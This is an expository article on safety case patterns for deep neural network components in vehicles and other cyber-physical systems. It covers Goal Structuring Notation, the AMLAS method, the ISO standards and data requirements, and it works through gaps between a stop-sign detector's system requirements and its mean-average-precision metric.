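# Safety case patterns for machine-learning components and cyber-physical systems with deep neural networks

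## Safety cases, reusable argument patterns and learned components

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Authorities in aviation, nuclear power, transport, healthcare and defence increasingly ask for one before they certify a system. A safety case pattern is a reusable template for such an argument, with blanks for the details of a particular system. Since about 2017, researchers have published patterns for cars, aircraft, trains and robots that contain deep neural networks. These are programs that learn their behaviour from examples and store it as a very large set of numbers. Many of the arguments engineers used for earlier software assume that someone wrote down the intended behaviour, which nobody has done for these components.

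### Who writes a safety case, and how it looks on paper

According to *Assurance of System Safety* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2019), British and Australian regulation treats a system as safe once its makers have reduced every relevant risk so far that the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the safety case, the makers argue that they have reached that point. They don't have to show that the system is free of risk.

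Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, describe how a safety case comes about. System engineers write down what the system must do. Safety engineers look for hazards in that description and turn them into safety requirements, such as a maximum failure rate or a backup component, which then constrain the design. The safety case refers to the requirements, design documents, hazard analyses and test reports rather than containing them, so a change in any of them can undermine the argument. Its readers are the developers, independent assessors and the certification authority. Many authors call the document an "assurance case", a broader term that also covers security and other properties.

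Most authors draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community interest company, maintains the definition in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram the strategy that links a claim to the smaller claims beneath it, and a circle a reference to evidence. Rounded boxes give context, and ovals marked "A" give assumptions. Suppose an engineer argues for the brakes of an ordinary car:

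- Claim: the braking system is acceptably safe.
- Context for that claim: a passenger car on public roads, serviced on schedule.
- Strategy: take each identified hazard in turn, assuming that the hazard analysis found every credible one.
- Smaller claim: if one hydraulic circuit leaks, the other still stops the car within the required distance.
- Evidence: the report of stopping tests with one circuit drained.

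The engineer may also want to claim that the brakes never engage unprompted, but have no support for it yet. GSN marks such an undeveloped claim with a hollow diamond under the box, so the reader can see where the argument is incomplete.

An author who draws lines connecting two claims to a third above them asserts that if both are true, the third is true. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath the point where they attach. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported, so it is a good place for a sceptical reader to start. If the hazard analysis for the car overlooked brakes that fade on a long descent, every smaller claim in the diagram could be true and the top claim still false. SCSC states that the notation records what an author asserts, and that drawing the diagram does not establish that those assertions are true.

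### Patterns and how engineers fill them in

The safety researcher Tim Kelly introduced patterns for safety cases, borrowing the idea from software engineering, where programmers kept catalogues of standard designs. In *A PRISMA-Driven Bibliometric Analysis of the Scientific Literature on Assurance Case Patterns*, Odu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 92 studies on such patterns from January 2003 to October 2023, with machine learning among the newer subjects. In GSN, a pattern looks like an ordinary argument with placeholders in some of the boxes. Extra symbols show where the author must repeat a branch (once per hazard, for instance), may omit one, or must choose between several. The author instantiates the pattern by replacing every placeholder with the claims, documents and results of one system.

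SCSC illustrates an argument template with an example from aircraft brakes. The template's top claim is that a piece of software is acceptably safe to operate within a system, with both names left blank. A table names the braking system and its brake control software, and lists three hazards: the aircraft veers off the runway, it overruns the end, or overheated brakes catch fire. The template then yields one claim per hazard, stating that the software's contribution to that hazard is acceptably managed. The last column of the table should list those contributions. Filling it in requires a safety analysis, unlike the names, which take minutes, and for the brakes it contains only "TBD". SCSC allows this in a draft but considers it invalid in a finished argument.

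Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that reusing arguments saves effort and spreads good practice from one safety case to the next. They also warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. SCSC therefore asks anyone who publishes a pattern to state when it applies, which assumptions it depends on and what work remains after someone has filled it in. A mismatch in context can be hard to spot; one of SCSC's examples is test evidence from a computer whose processor runs at a different speed from the product's.

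### The control loop and the place of a neural network in it

Brakes are also an example of a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and acts on physical things in a continuous loop. In anti-lock brakes, sensors measure how fast each wheel turns. A program called the controller uses those speeds to determine whether a wheel is about to lock. It then sends commands to actuators, here the valves that release or restore brake pressure. The sensors measure how the wheel responds, and the loop repeats. Engineers call the physical thing under control, here the wheel on the road, the plant.

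An automated car runs a longer version of this loop. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, list the steps: the vehicle senses, locates itself, perceives its surroundings, predicts how others will move, plans, checks and selects a course, actuates, and then observes the consequences.

The neural network most often sits near the start of the system, between the sensors and the component that makes decisions. In Paterson and colleagues' example, conventional software cleans and resizes frames from a video camera. A network called an object detector then draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as a "car" or a type of traffic sign. These results and information from other sensors go into a database that tracks objects over time. A decision component reads the database and commands the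 brakes, accelerator and steering. In other designs the network does far more. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vision-language-action systems, in which one model takes in camera images and a passenger's instructions in ordinary language and outputs driving actions.

The rest of the loop determines which of the network's errors matter. If the detector misses a stop sign altogether, the car may enter a junction at speed. Recognising a sign correctly but putting it in the wrong place can be just as bad. If the sign applies only to traffic leaving a motorway, for example, the car may brake hard on the main carriageway. A miss in a single frame may do no harm, because the camera captures the same sign in many frames and the decision component can use detections from the others. A general accuracy figure for the detector does not distinguish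 between these cases.

A vehicle's safety depends on its surroundings as well as its machinery, so developers define the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as roads, weather, speeds and light. These conditions are called its operational design domain, or ODD. A narrow part of an ODD might cover dry city streets by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at speeds between 10 and 15 metres per second. The ODD provides the context for the safety case's claims about the vehicle, so the argument doesn't cover any condition the developers overlooked. According to Paterson and colleagues, how to show that an ODD is complete is still being researched.

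### Why arguments for hand-written software do not carry over

Conventional safety-critical software starts from a specification, which states what the program must do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers build a safety argument on this specification. They divide the claim about the whole system into claims about its components, then use design checks, measurements of test coverage and formal proofs to show that each component behaves as specified. The approach depends on predictable behaviour and on people who understand how the parts work.

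Supervised learning, the usual way to train an object detector, has no such document. Developers collect pairs of inputs and labels, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x might be an image and y the label that a person gave it. They assume that y = f(x) for some unknown function f, and they adjust the network's parameters until its own function, h, comes close to f on the examples. The loss function measures how far apart the two are. People use machine learning to detect stop signs in street scenes because nobody can write down f for that task. A single high-definition frame contains over six million values, and rain, glare or a dented sign changes them in more ways than anyone could list. The examples therefore serve as the specification. If they include no stop signs in fog, the specification doesn't cover that case, and reviewers have no text in which they could notice the gap.

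A network can also do well on its examples and badly on everything else. Its users need generalisation, meaning that h works on new inputs, and developers keep separate sets of data to check for it. They fit the network to the training data, which Paterson and colleagues call development data, and use internal test data to compare candidate models during development. They do not see the verification data, which serve only to check the finished model. Keeping that last set apart guards against unintentional bias, because a team that repeatedly looks at the same test results will tend to pick whichever model happens to suit that test.

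An assessor learns less from inspecting a trained network than from inspecting conventional software. In the source code of an anti-lock controller, the assessor can follow the path from a wheel speed to a valve command, but a trained network's file holds arrays of numbers. Lee and colleagues conclude that arguments which trace a requirement through to the part that fulfils it cannot fully apply. Some of the other difficulties they raise belong mainly to generative AI, which writes text or code, such as abilities that come to light only after deployment and models that an outside supplier updates without notice. A car maker can avoid unannounced updates to an object detector by freezing it before release. The frozen detector still lacks a specification and a readable interior, and the patterns for learned components have to work around both problems.

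### What the ISO documents cover

For road vehicles, three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define the risks that the safety argument addresses. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems, including their software, malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the specification was inadequate or the system does not perform well enough. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the risks that AI elements add, whether from inadequate outputs, development errors or hardware faults.

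An example from Gleirscher and Kugele shows the difference between the first two. A mobile robot that cannot stop early enough for moving obstacles may kill someone even though every component works as designed. Most worries about neural networks are of this kind. A detector that overlooks a pedestrian has usually done what its training led it to do, rather than malfunctioned.

The second edition of ISO 26262 was published in 2018. A third is on the way, since *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, lists October 2024 as the start of work on a new version of Part 7, which covers production and operation. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), and ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), are both in their first editions, and ISO lists both as due for revision.

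ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 give little detail on neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that the first two do not mention them explicitly, and rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the fullest guidance on machine learning. However, according to ISO's summary, ISO/PAS 8800 does not focus on the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

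In practice, a single vehicle function falls under more than one document. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines software that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained model and the AI system around it, while ISO 26262 still covers the function as a whole and its conventional parts. This division can cause problems because ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this has not been done for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves under set conditions and hand control back to the driver on request.

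### The main published patterns

Kurd, Kelly and Austin proposed a safety argument for neural networks in 2007. Burton and colleagues addressed automated driving in 2017, and Schwalbe and colleagues addressed the perception networks of cars in 2020. Picardi and colleagues at York published a pattern for medical diagnosis in 2019 and a more general set in 2020. Picardi and every co-author on those two papers later worked on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method with patterns for each stage. It first appeared in 2021, and the article by Paterson and colleagues is its journal version. AMLAS is meant for networks trained in advance on labelled examples and leaves out generative models, so the instruction-following cars of Yu and colleagues fall outside its main scope.

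In *A Safety Case Pattern for Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Wozniak, Cârlan and colleagues (2020) start from the fact that ISO 26262 does not address machine learning, and try their pattern on a pedestrian-avoidance system. Kaur and colleagues (2020) wrote theirs for cyber-physical systems with deep neural networks.

Kelly's patterns were templates drawn from safety cases that had already succeeded. Paterson and colleagues write that machine learning has no established safety practice, so the newer patterns are closer to proposals. The newer patterns also differ from one another in what their top claim covers. It covers the learned component in AMLAS and in the work of Wozniak and colleagues, and the system containing that component in the work of Kaur and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues.

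| Pattern | Top claim | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wozniak and colleagues, 2020 | The learned component correctly implements its safety requirements | Data quality, model training, monitoring in operation |
| Kaur and colleagues, 2020 | The cyber-physical system containing the network is safe | Robustness testing and evaluation of the network |
| AMLAS, 2021 (journal version 2025) | The learned component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Expert review or simulation of the requirements, checks on the data, verification results |
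| Yu and colleagues, 2026 | The driving system rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones | Hazard analysis by driving scenario, system documents and outputs |

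## From a hazard of the whole system to a requirement on the neural network

A hazard analysis of an automated car yields requirements on the car, for example that it must stop at stop signs. Engineers can't train or test an object detector directly against such a requirement, because a detector only outputs boxes and labels. They have to translate it into numerical requirements that they can test the detector against, and then argue that a detector that meets them makes the car safe enough. The first two of the six stages of AMLAS, the method from the University of York, cover this translation. Its worked example, a stop-sign detector, is detailed enough to check, and the translation has several gaps.

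### The six stages

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wrote the first version for safety engineers and for developers of machine learning (ML). The stages are:

1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements the ML component has to meet, and in what environment.
2. Requirements: they restate these as ML safety requirements, which are measurable conditions on the trained model.
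3. Data: they specify, collect and check the examples.
4. Learning: developers train candidate models, choose one and record their reasons.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the chosen model against the ML safety requirements.
6. Deployment: engineers check that the model still performs on the vehicle's own hardware, and plan how to watch it in use.

Engineers instantiate a pattern at the end of each stage, and the completed patterns together form the safety case for the component. They do this alongside development and often return to earlier stages. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, for example, the team may need to add foggy images or reconsider the requirement.

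### Stage 1: what the component has to do

The top claim of the safety case, G1.1, is that the ML component satisfies its allocated system safety requirements in the defined environment. The context for the claim is the list of requirements and descriptions of the environment, the system and the component. The argument below G1.1 has a development branch, which stages 2 to 5 supply, and a deployment branch, which stage 6 supplies.

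G1.1 also assumes (A1.1) that the safety process for the whole system has identified the component's requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues leave the evidence for A1.1 to the safety case of the whole system. If the analysts never considered a stop sign held by a road worker, every claim below G1.1 can be true while the car drives past him without stopping. The guidance partly protects against this by requiring a safety analysis of the model's own outputs and requiring any new failure to be reported to the system's engineers.

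Requirements at this stage do not mention machine learning. They depend heavily on what surrounds the component. A second, conventional sensor that can also find the sign allows less strict requirements on the detector, and so may a human supervisor, although people tend to trust automation more than they should.

For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of missed signs that would be acceptable per 1,000 miles, which an engineer might set by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. The engineer next works out in how many frames the detector must find a sign before the decision component can react safely. The distance comes from braking. A car at 15 metres per second that takes one second to react, and then brakes at a comfortable 2 metres per second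 squared, needs about 71 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second it needs 120. Paterson and colleagues do not show their own calculation, but they arrive at these requirements:

- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- SR2: in each frame, the chance of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where there is none is below 1%.
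- SR3: the reported position is at most 1.2 metres from the true one.

SR2 is meant to prevent needless braking, which could cause a rear-end collision, and SR3 is meant to prevent the car from obeying a sign for another road. Whether these limits are adequate depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames per second, a detector just inside the SR2 limit would report a non-existent stop sign about once every three seconds. The decision component therefore has to ignore isolated detections, and a later change to that component can invalidate SR2 even if the network stays the same.

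### Hazards that arise from correct outputs

SR1, SR2 and SR3 all concern errors: a sign missed, invented or misplaced. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, explain why a list of errors may be too short. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a component's output can bring the whole system into a dangerous state. They sort these modes by whether the output was accurate and whether the component was performing as its developers expected from validation:

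- Expected and accurate: a lane-keeping system measures its distance correctly, but from old lane markings that no longer apply, and the car moves into the neighbouring lane.
- Expected, with error: the developers did not allow for sensor errors, so the edge of the lane seems farther away than it is and the car drifts across it.
- Unexpected and accurate: an unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left earns the highest reward. Another aircraft appears head-on at short range, where the rules of the air require both to bank right.
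- Unexpected, with error: a detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background.

"Accurate" here means within set bounds of the correct or optimal value. An accurate output can still be unsafe, because the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs is separate from these bounds. The stop-sign detector has the same problem. Suppose a lorry ahead is carrying a real stop sign to roadworks. A detector that draws a perfect box around the sign makes none of the errors in SR1 to SR3, but the car may still brake hard on an open road.

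Smith and colleagues give a pattern for arguing that engineers have dealt with the expected-and-accurate mode. For each output, the engineer shows either that it is harmless when accurate or that some other mechanism blocks it once it crosses the safety threshold. A parallel branch covers the known causes of the mode, such as hazardous conditions missing from the training data. The engineer repeats the argument for every hazard the component might contribute to. Smith and colleagues do not consider their list of causes complete, and their analysis excludes interactions with other components. Analysts can therefore use the modes to look for hazards they would otherwise overlook, which can strengthen A1.1 but not prove it.

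### Stage 2: from the component to the model

Stage 2 concerns the trained model alone, without the computer it runs on. Its five claims fit together as follows.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G2.1 | The model, as developed, satisfies the safety requirements from stage 1 | G2.2 and G2.3 |
| G2.2 | The model satisfies the ML safety requirements | G2.4 and G2.5, plus arguments about the data and the training |
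| G2.3 | The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of those from stage 1 | Expert review or simulation |
| G2.4 | The model meets the requirements on performance | Verification results |
| G2.5 | The model meets the requirements on robustness | Verification results |

The argument needs both G2.2 and G2.3, because a model can be dangerous either if it fails to meet its ML safety requirements or if it meets them but they are the wrong requirements. Some requirements can't be translated into ML safety requirements. For example, meeting a deadline in milliseconds depends on the computer as well as the model, so Hawkins and colleagues have engineers test it later on the integrated component.

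They call the main difficulty a "semantic gap" between what people intend the component to do and what the explicit requirements state. A human driver needs no definition of noticing a pedestrian, but the component does. In one of their examples, the requirement to identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position becomes a requirement that no bounding box be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian. General performance scores are a poor substitute for such limits because they count all mistakes alike, even though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph does more harm than reading it as 30 mph.

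For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues nevertheless fold SR1, SR2 and SR3 into one general score. Their requirement MLR1 sets a minimum of 0.90 for the detector's mean average precision on stop signs. That score is built up from simpler ones:

- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. Testers count a prediction as correct if its IoU exceeds a chosen value, often 0.5.
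- Precision is the number of correct boxes divided by the number of all predicted boxes.
- Recall is the number of signs found divided by the number of signs present.
- Average precision combines the last two. A detector gives every box a confidence score, and its users ignore boxes below some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its highest possible value is 1.
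- Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precisions for different kinds of object. For stop signs alone it is simply their average precision.

MLR2 then requires the same score over a range of conditions: four levels each of rain and fog, four glare settings, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction of the sign and damage to it. There are 1,728 combinations of these conditions, but only 16 if one feature at a time is varied from a clear day. The wording of MLR2 fits either reading. It also fits a single average over all conditions, in which good results on clear days could offset failures in thick fog. A safety case would have to state which reading the engineers tested.

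### Testing the translation

If a detector finds the stop sign in 90% of the test frames that contain one, cannot find it in the other 10% at any threshold, and never reports a sign that isn't there, its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, where the curve ends. The area under this precision-recall curve is 1 × 0.90 = 0.90, so the detector meets MLR1. However, it fails SR1 because it misses twice as many frames as SR1 allows.

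SR2 can fail in the same way, because precision compares false boxes with correct boxes, while SR2 compares false detections with the frames in which they could occur. A detector might be tested on 1,000 frames with one stop sign each and 100 frames with none. If it finds all the signs but also reports a sign in 10 of the empty frames, its average precision is above 0.95, whatever confidence scores it gave the 10 false boxes. Yet its false-alarm rate on empty frames is 10%, ten times the limit.

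SR3 concerns distance on the road, but MLR1 tests overlap in the image. A box that surrounds the sign but is 10% too wide and 10% too tall has an IoU of about 0.83, which counts as correct under the usual threshold. If the car judges distance by apparent size, it will place a sign that is 80 metres away some 7 metres too close. Paterson and colleagues recognise that the two measures differ, and ask engineers to calculate distances from the development images and show that an overlap too poor for MLR1 also violates SR3. To justify MLR1, however, engineers must show the converse, that any box which violates SR3 also fails the overlap test, and the oversized box is a counterexample.

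Average precision also summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one. A detector with an excellent score will miss many signs if the threshold is too high.

SR1 itself does not clearly distinguish misses scattered across many signs from misses concentrated on a few, and no choice of metric for the model will fix this. A car at 15 metres per second, with a camera that takes 30 frames per second, records about 160 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. One detector might miss 8 scattered frames for every sign, and the car would stop every time. Another might find 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and the twentieth, perhaps a badly faded one, in none. Both detectors are right in 95% of frames, but the second car would drive through one stop sign in twenty. Since SR1 refers to "any stop sign", a strict reader could apply the 95% to each sign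 separately, and the second detector would then fail. MLR1 rules out this reading because it pools the frames of all signs, so both detectors can score 0.95.

The safety case should expose these problems at claim G2.3, where the evidence is an expert review or a simulation of a system that meets the ML safety requirements. A reviewer who does the arithmetic will find the 0.90 problem in minutes. The problem with the faded sign is harder to find by simulation. If the simulated detector misses frames at random, it will eventually detect every sign, and the requirement will look sufficient. The simulated errors have to cluster as the real detector's do, but the engineers may not know that pattern until they have trained the detector.

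Stage 6 offers another chance to check SR1, SR2 and SR3, which the deployed model must still satisfy. But in the example, the engineers check them by rerunning the stage 5 verification activities, which target MLR1 and MLR2.

AMLAS does not force anyone to rely on a single score. Hawkins and colleagues warn that relying too much on one measure tends to produce systems that pass their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways. Separate limits would close most of the gaps: a minimum recall for each sign at the threshold the car uses, a maximum false-alarm rate on empty frames and a maximum position error in metres. The fault is therefore in the example rather than the pattern. But AMLAS's designers wrote the example, and they list how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements among their open questions. A less experienced engineer can easily instantiate G2.3 with a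 signed review and never test the claim.

### Two other ways to arrive at requirements

Two patterns with different starting points appeared in the workshop volume of Casimiro, Ortmeier and colleagues (2020), *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*. In one of them, Wozniak and colleagues treat machine learning as a third technology beside hardware and software. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, already has engineers break a requirement on the system down into requirements on hardware and on software. Wozniak and colleagues add requirements on ML components, which lets a car maker extend an existing safety case without starting again. The claim that a component correctly implements such a requirement then rests on four lines of argument:

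- the engineers have divided the requirement correctly into smaller ones, and the component satisfies each of them;
- the design of the model is appropriate;
- the developers have implemented and trained it correctly;
- the data are appropriate, a line that has no counterpart for hardware or software.

A requirement can affect some of these lines more than others. In the pedestrian-avoidance example, one smaller requirement concerns partly hidden pedestrians, so it affects which images the team collects. Another requires the network to report how uncertain it is, which affects the choice of design. The parent requirement is less convincing. It specifies a box around each "perceived" pedestrian within 20 metres, with accurate coordinates and dimensions. Read literally, it does not cover a pedestrian whom the network fails to perceive, and it gives no figure for "accurate". Wozniak and colleagues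 call it debatable whether engineers can refine system requirements to the level of an ML component at all, but they assume that requirements of some form will be necessary.

Schwalbe and colleagues, in the same volume, derive a requirement from each known weakness of neural networks. For example, a network may generalise poorly to rain if few training images show it. They therefore require safe performance across the whole domain and in every safety-critical part of it, with separate arguments for attributes such as a pedestrian's age, the weather and how much of the person is hidden.

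A network may also reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. If the pedestrians in the training images often stand beneath traffic lights, it may learn to predict a pedestrian beneath every traffic light. The network must therefore represent the relevant features internally and reason from them correctly. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can also alter the output drastically, so the output must stay stable under every such change that could realistically occur.

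MLR1 and MLR2 contain no equivalent of the requirement about internal reasoning. A detector that recognised stop signs by the junctions behind them could score well on both and then ignore a sign at an unusual junction. However, an engineer cannot work out from a known weakness how well the network must perform. The 95% figure, whatever its faults, comes from an argument about missed signs and braking distances, and could not have been derived from a list of weaknesses. Schwalbe and colleagues also concede that identifying every relevant small change to the input remains a challenge, and a list of known weaknesses leaves out any that nobody has discovered yet.

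Later work brings this approach closer to hazard analysis. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) organises the safety work around such weaknesses, which it calls "safety concerns", and fits this work to ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* applies the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to five limitations, in generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. For each one, analysts name a hazard and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still regain control. For example, a slow network may leave the car too little time to brake, so the safety goal is to deliver perception results within safety-critical deadlines. The goal for generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and previously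 unseen scenarios. This goal ties the weakness to a hazard, but again no one can test it until someone supplies the numbers.

### From a safe component to a safe system

All of these patterns rest on a list of requirements for the component. In *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks*, Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues (2020) object that earlier patterns of this kind argue about what a component must do, which gives no assurance about the specification of the entire system. They add that it is hard to prove that a list of requirements for an ML component is exhaustive, so such an argument is difficult to extend from the component to the system. They prefer to argue from the behaviour of the whole control loop.

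The York researchers agree that safety has to be assured for the whole system. Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the component and tell readers not to use it in isolation, and Paterson and colleagues write that it has to be combined with guidance on the wider system. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, places the claim about the model under a claim that the engineers have acceptably managed the component's contribution to system safety. That higher claim also rests on claims about integration, monitoring and updates, so verifying the model supports only part of it.

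The system-level case has to come from elsewhere. Paterson and colleagues point to ISO 21448 for cars and, for any domain, to SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a companion method that includes guidance on building the overall safety case for an autonomous system. The BIG argument, a later proposal from York, also covers the whole AI system. In a safety case that combines these methods, the engineers replace assumption A1.1 with a reference to the part of the system's safety case that shows how they found the hazards and allocated the requirements.

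The connection between a vehicle's safety case and an ML component's safety case needs its own argument. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the vehicle, that the newer safety cases for ML components state requirements for the component, and that no argument connects the two. They propose a template for this argument, the Integration Safety Case for Perception, and apply it in a detailed case study. In AMLAS, A1.1 and G2.3 are the two ends of the connection, and the stop-sign example fails at G2.3.

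The objection about exhaustive lists still applies. A system-level case can show that analysts searched for hazards methodically, and Picardi and colleagues ask for an explicit argument that the ML safety requirements are complete with respect to the system's requirements and the operating conditions. Such an argument can make a gap less likely but can't rule one out in an environment as varied as a public road. Hawkins and colleagues consider even a credible set of concrete requirements for such an environment very hard to write down, let alone a complete one.

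## The claim that the data are sufficient

Paterson and colleagues treat the labelled images as encoding the specification that a stop-sign detector otherwise lacks, and stage 3 of AMLAS requires an argument that the images encode it well enough. Engineers also test the detector on images, so a gap in the data can affect both training and testing. For example, if nobody collected a picture of a stop sign in fog, the detector never learns that case and the test never includes it.

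### Two claims and four properties

The top claim of stage 3 is that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. It rests on two others:

- The data requirements are sufficient: data that meet them make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements.
- The data that the team collected meet those requirements.

(The diagram in the journal article misnumbers these as G2.2 and G2.3, which belong to stage 2.) A report that justifies the requirements supports the first claim, and validation results support the second, one set for each of four properties. Relevance is how well the data represent the operating environment and the vehicle's equipment. Completeness is whether they include the conditions named in the robustness requirement. Accuracy concerns labels and processing, and balance the number of samples in each class. For the stop-sign detector,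 Paterson and colleagues give these examples:

| Property | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | DR1: the images sufficiently represent those from the vehicle's camera | The camera was a different one, with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Relevance | DR2: all road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must find and remove those with irrelevant signs |
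| Accuracy | DR3: each box contains the whole stop sign, even if something hides part of it | The labelling staff had training, and the team checked a random sample |
| Balance | DR4: there are equally many samples of each sign in the Highway Code | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs |
| Completeness | DR5: the samples represent each viable combination of the listed conditions | There were too few images of heavy rain, so the team added synthetic ones |

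The German images show why AMLAS separates the two claims. Once the team has removed the irrelevant signs, the data meet DR2, but the images still show German roads, where traffic keeps to the right and stop signs usually stand on the right. In the UK both are on the left, so a detector trained on these images may learn to expect signs on the wrong side. DR2 does not rule this out because it specifies the signs but not the roads. The team cannot find this fault by checking the data against DR2, because the fault is in the requirement.

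DR4 has the opposite problem. Merging the wildlife warnings equalises the classes, but the Highway Code lists those signs separately, so the data still fail DR4 as written. This probably does little harm to a stop-sign detector. If so, a safety case should include that reasoning and a revised DR4, rather than use the merged class as evidence that the data meet the original requirement.

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues at Bosch and York applied the four properties to real data in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020). They wrote 14 data requirements for a car on UK roads and checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against them. They judged only two requirements clearly met, those on image format and camera position. JAAD has no UK crossings, no fog and nobody running. In most images the pedestrians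 are much closer than the 50 metres at which the car must decide whether to stop. A detector trained on JAAD had an average miss rate of 47% for unobscured pedestrians 50 to 75 pixels tall, against 8% for those of 100 to 200 pixels. Small figures are harder to detect anyway, so the lack of distant pedestrians may not fully explain the difference. Without written requirements, the team would have had no reason to check whether the data included enough distant pedestrians.

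### Which mixture of images to collect

Wozniak and colleagues divide their argument about data into 13 goals:

- G9.1: the data satisfy the ML requirement in question. A requirement to handle images with up to 25% blur, for instance, implies that the data include blurred images.
- G9.2: the labels are correct.
- G9.3: the data cover the domain. Beneath this are a distribution comparable to that in operation (G9.6), safety-critical scenes (G9.7), adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the network (G9.8), corner cases (G9.9), variations and relations such as a mother carrying a child (G9.10), and images from the region where the car will drive (G9.11).
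- G9.4: the training, validation and test sets do not overlap.
- G9.5: there are enough data, commonly split 60/20/20 between the three sets.
- G9.12 and G9.13: an analysis shows that the data cover the ODD and adhere to the requirement.

Under G9.4, even different images of the same situation count as overlap if they are in different sets. The stop-sign car's camera records about 160 frames as it approaches one sign. If a team splits the frames at random, nearly every sign will appear in all three sets, and the test will partly measure how well the detector has memorized particular signs. The team therefore has to split by sign or by place. For G9.5, a 60/20/20 split fixes only the proportions of the sets, not their sizes. A fifth of 500 images is 100, which is very few for a safety claim.

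The two patterns differ most on the mixture of samples. AMLAS requires enough samples of each class, and in its example DR4 the numbers are equal. G9.6 requires the mixture found on the road. For verification data, Paterson and colleagues drop balance and completeness and expect the set to over-represent realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble. Picardi and colleagues have a separate assurance team search for difficult and rare cases.

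Each mixture suits a different purpose. Suppose 1% of stop signs are seen in fog, and a detector misses 2% of signs in clear air and 30% in fog.

| Mixture | Share of fog | Measured miss rate | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in operation | 1% | 2.3% | Estimating how often the detector will fail on the road |
| Balanced | 50% | 16% | Training |
| Mostly hard cases | 80% | 24.4% | Finding faults |

Training adjusts the network to reduce its average error over the examples. If only 1% of them show fog, the network can do badly in fog with little effect on that average, so developers include more foggy images. The balanced set, however, overstates the failure rate on the road sevenfold. A test set with the operational mixture gives the right overall rate, but 1,000 such images contain only about 10 with fog, too few to measure the miss rate there. If engineers know how often each condition occurs,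 they can also measure the miss rate in each condition separately and weight the results accordingly.

A safety case should therefore state the intended mixture for each set. Neither pattern makes this easy. In AMLAS, the top claim of stage 3 covers the development, internal test and verification data together, and has branches for completeness and balance beneath it. However, stage 5 exempts the verification data from both. Wozniak and colleagues ask for a realistic distribution and extra corner cases in the same data sets, but each added corner case makes the distribution less realistic.

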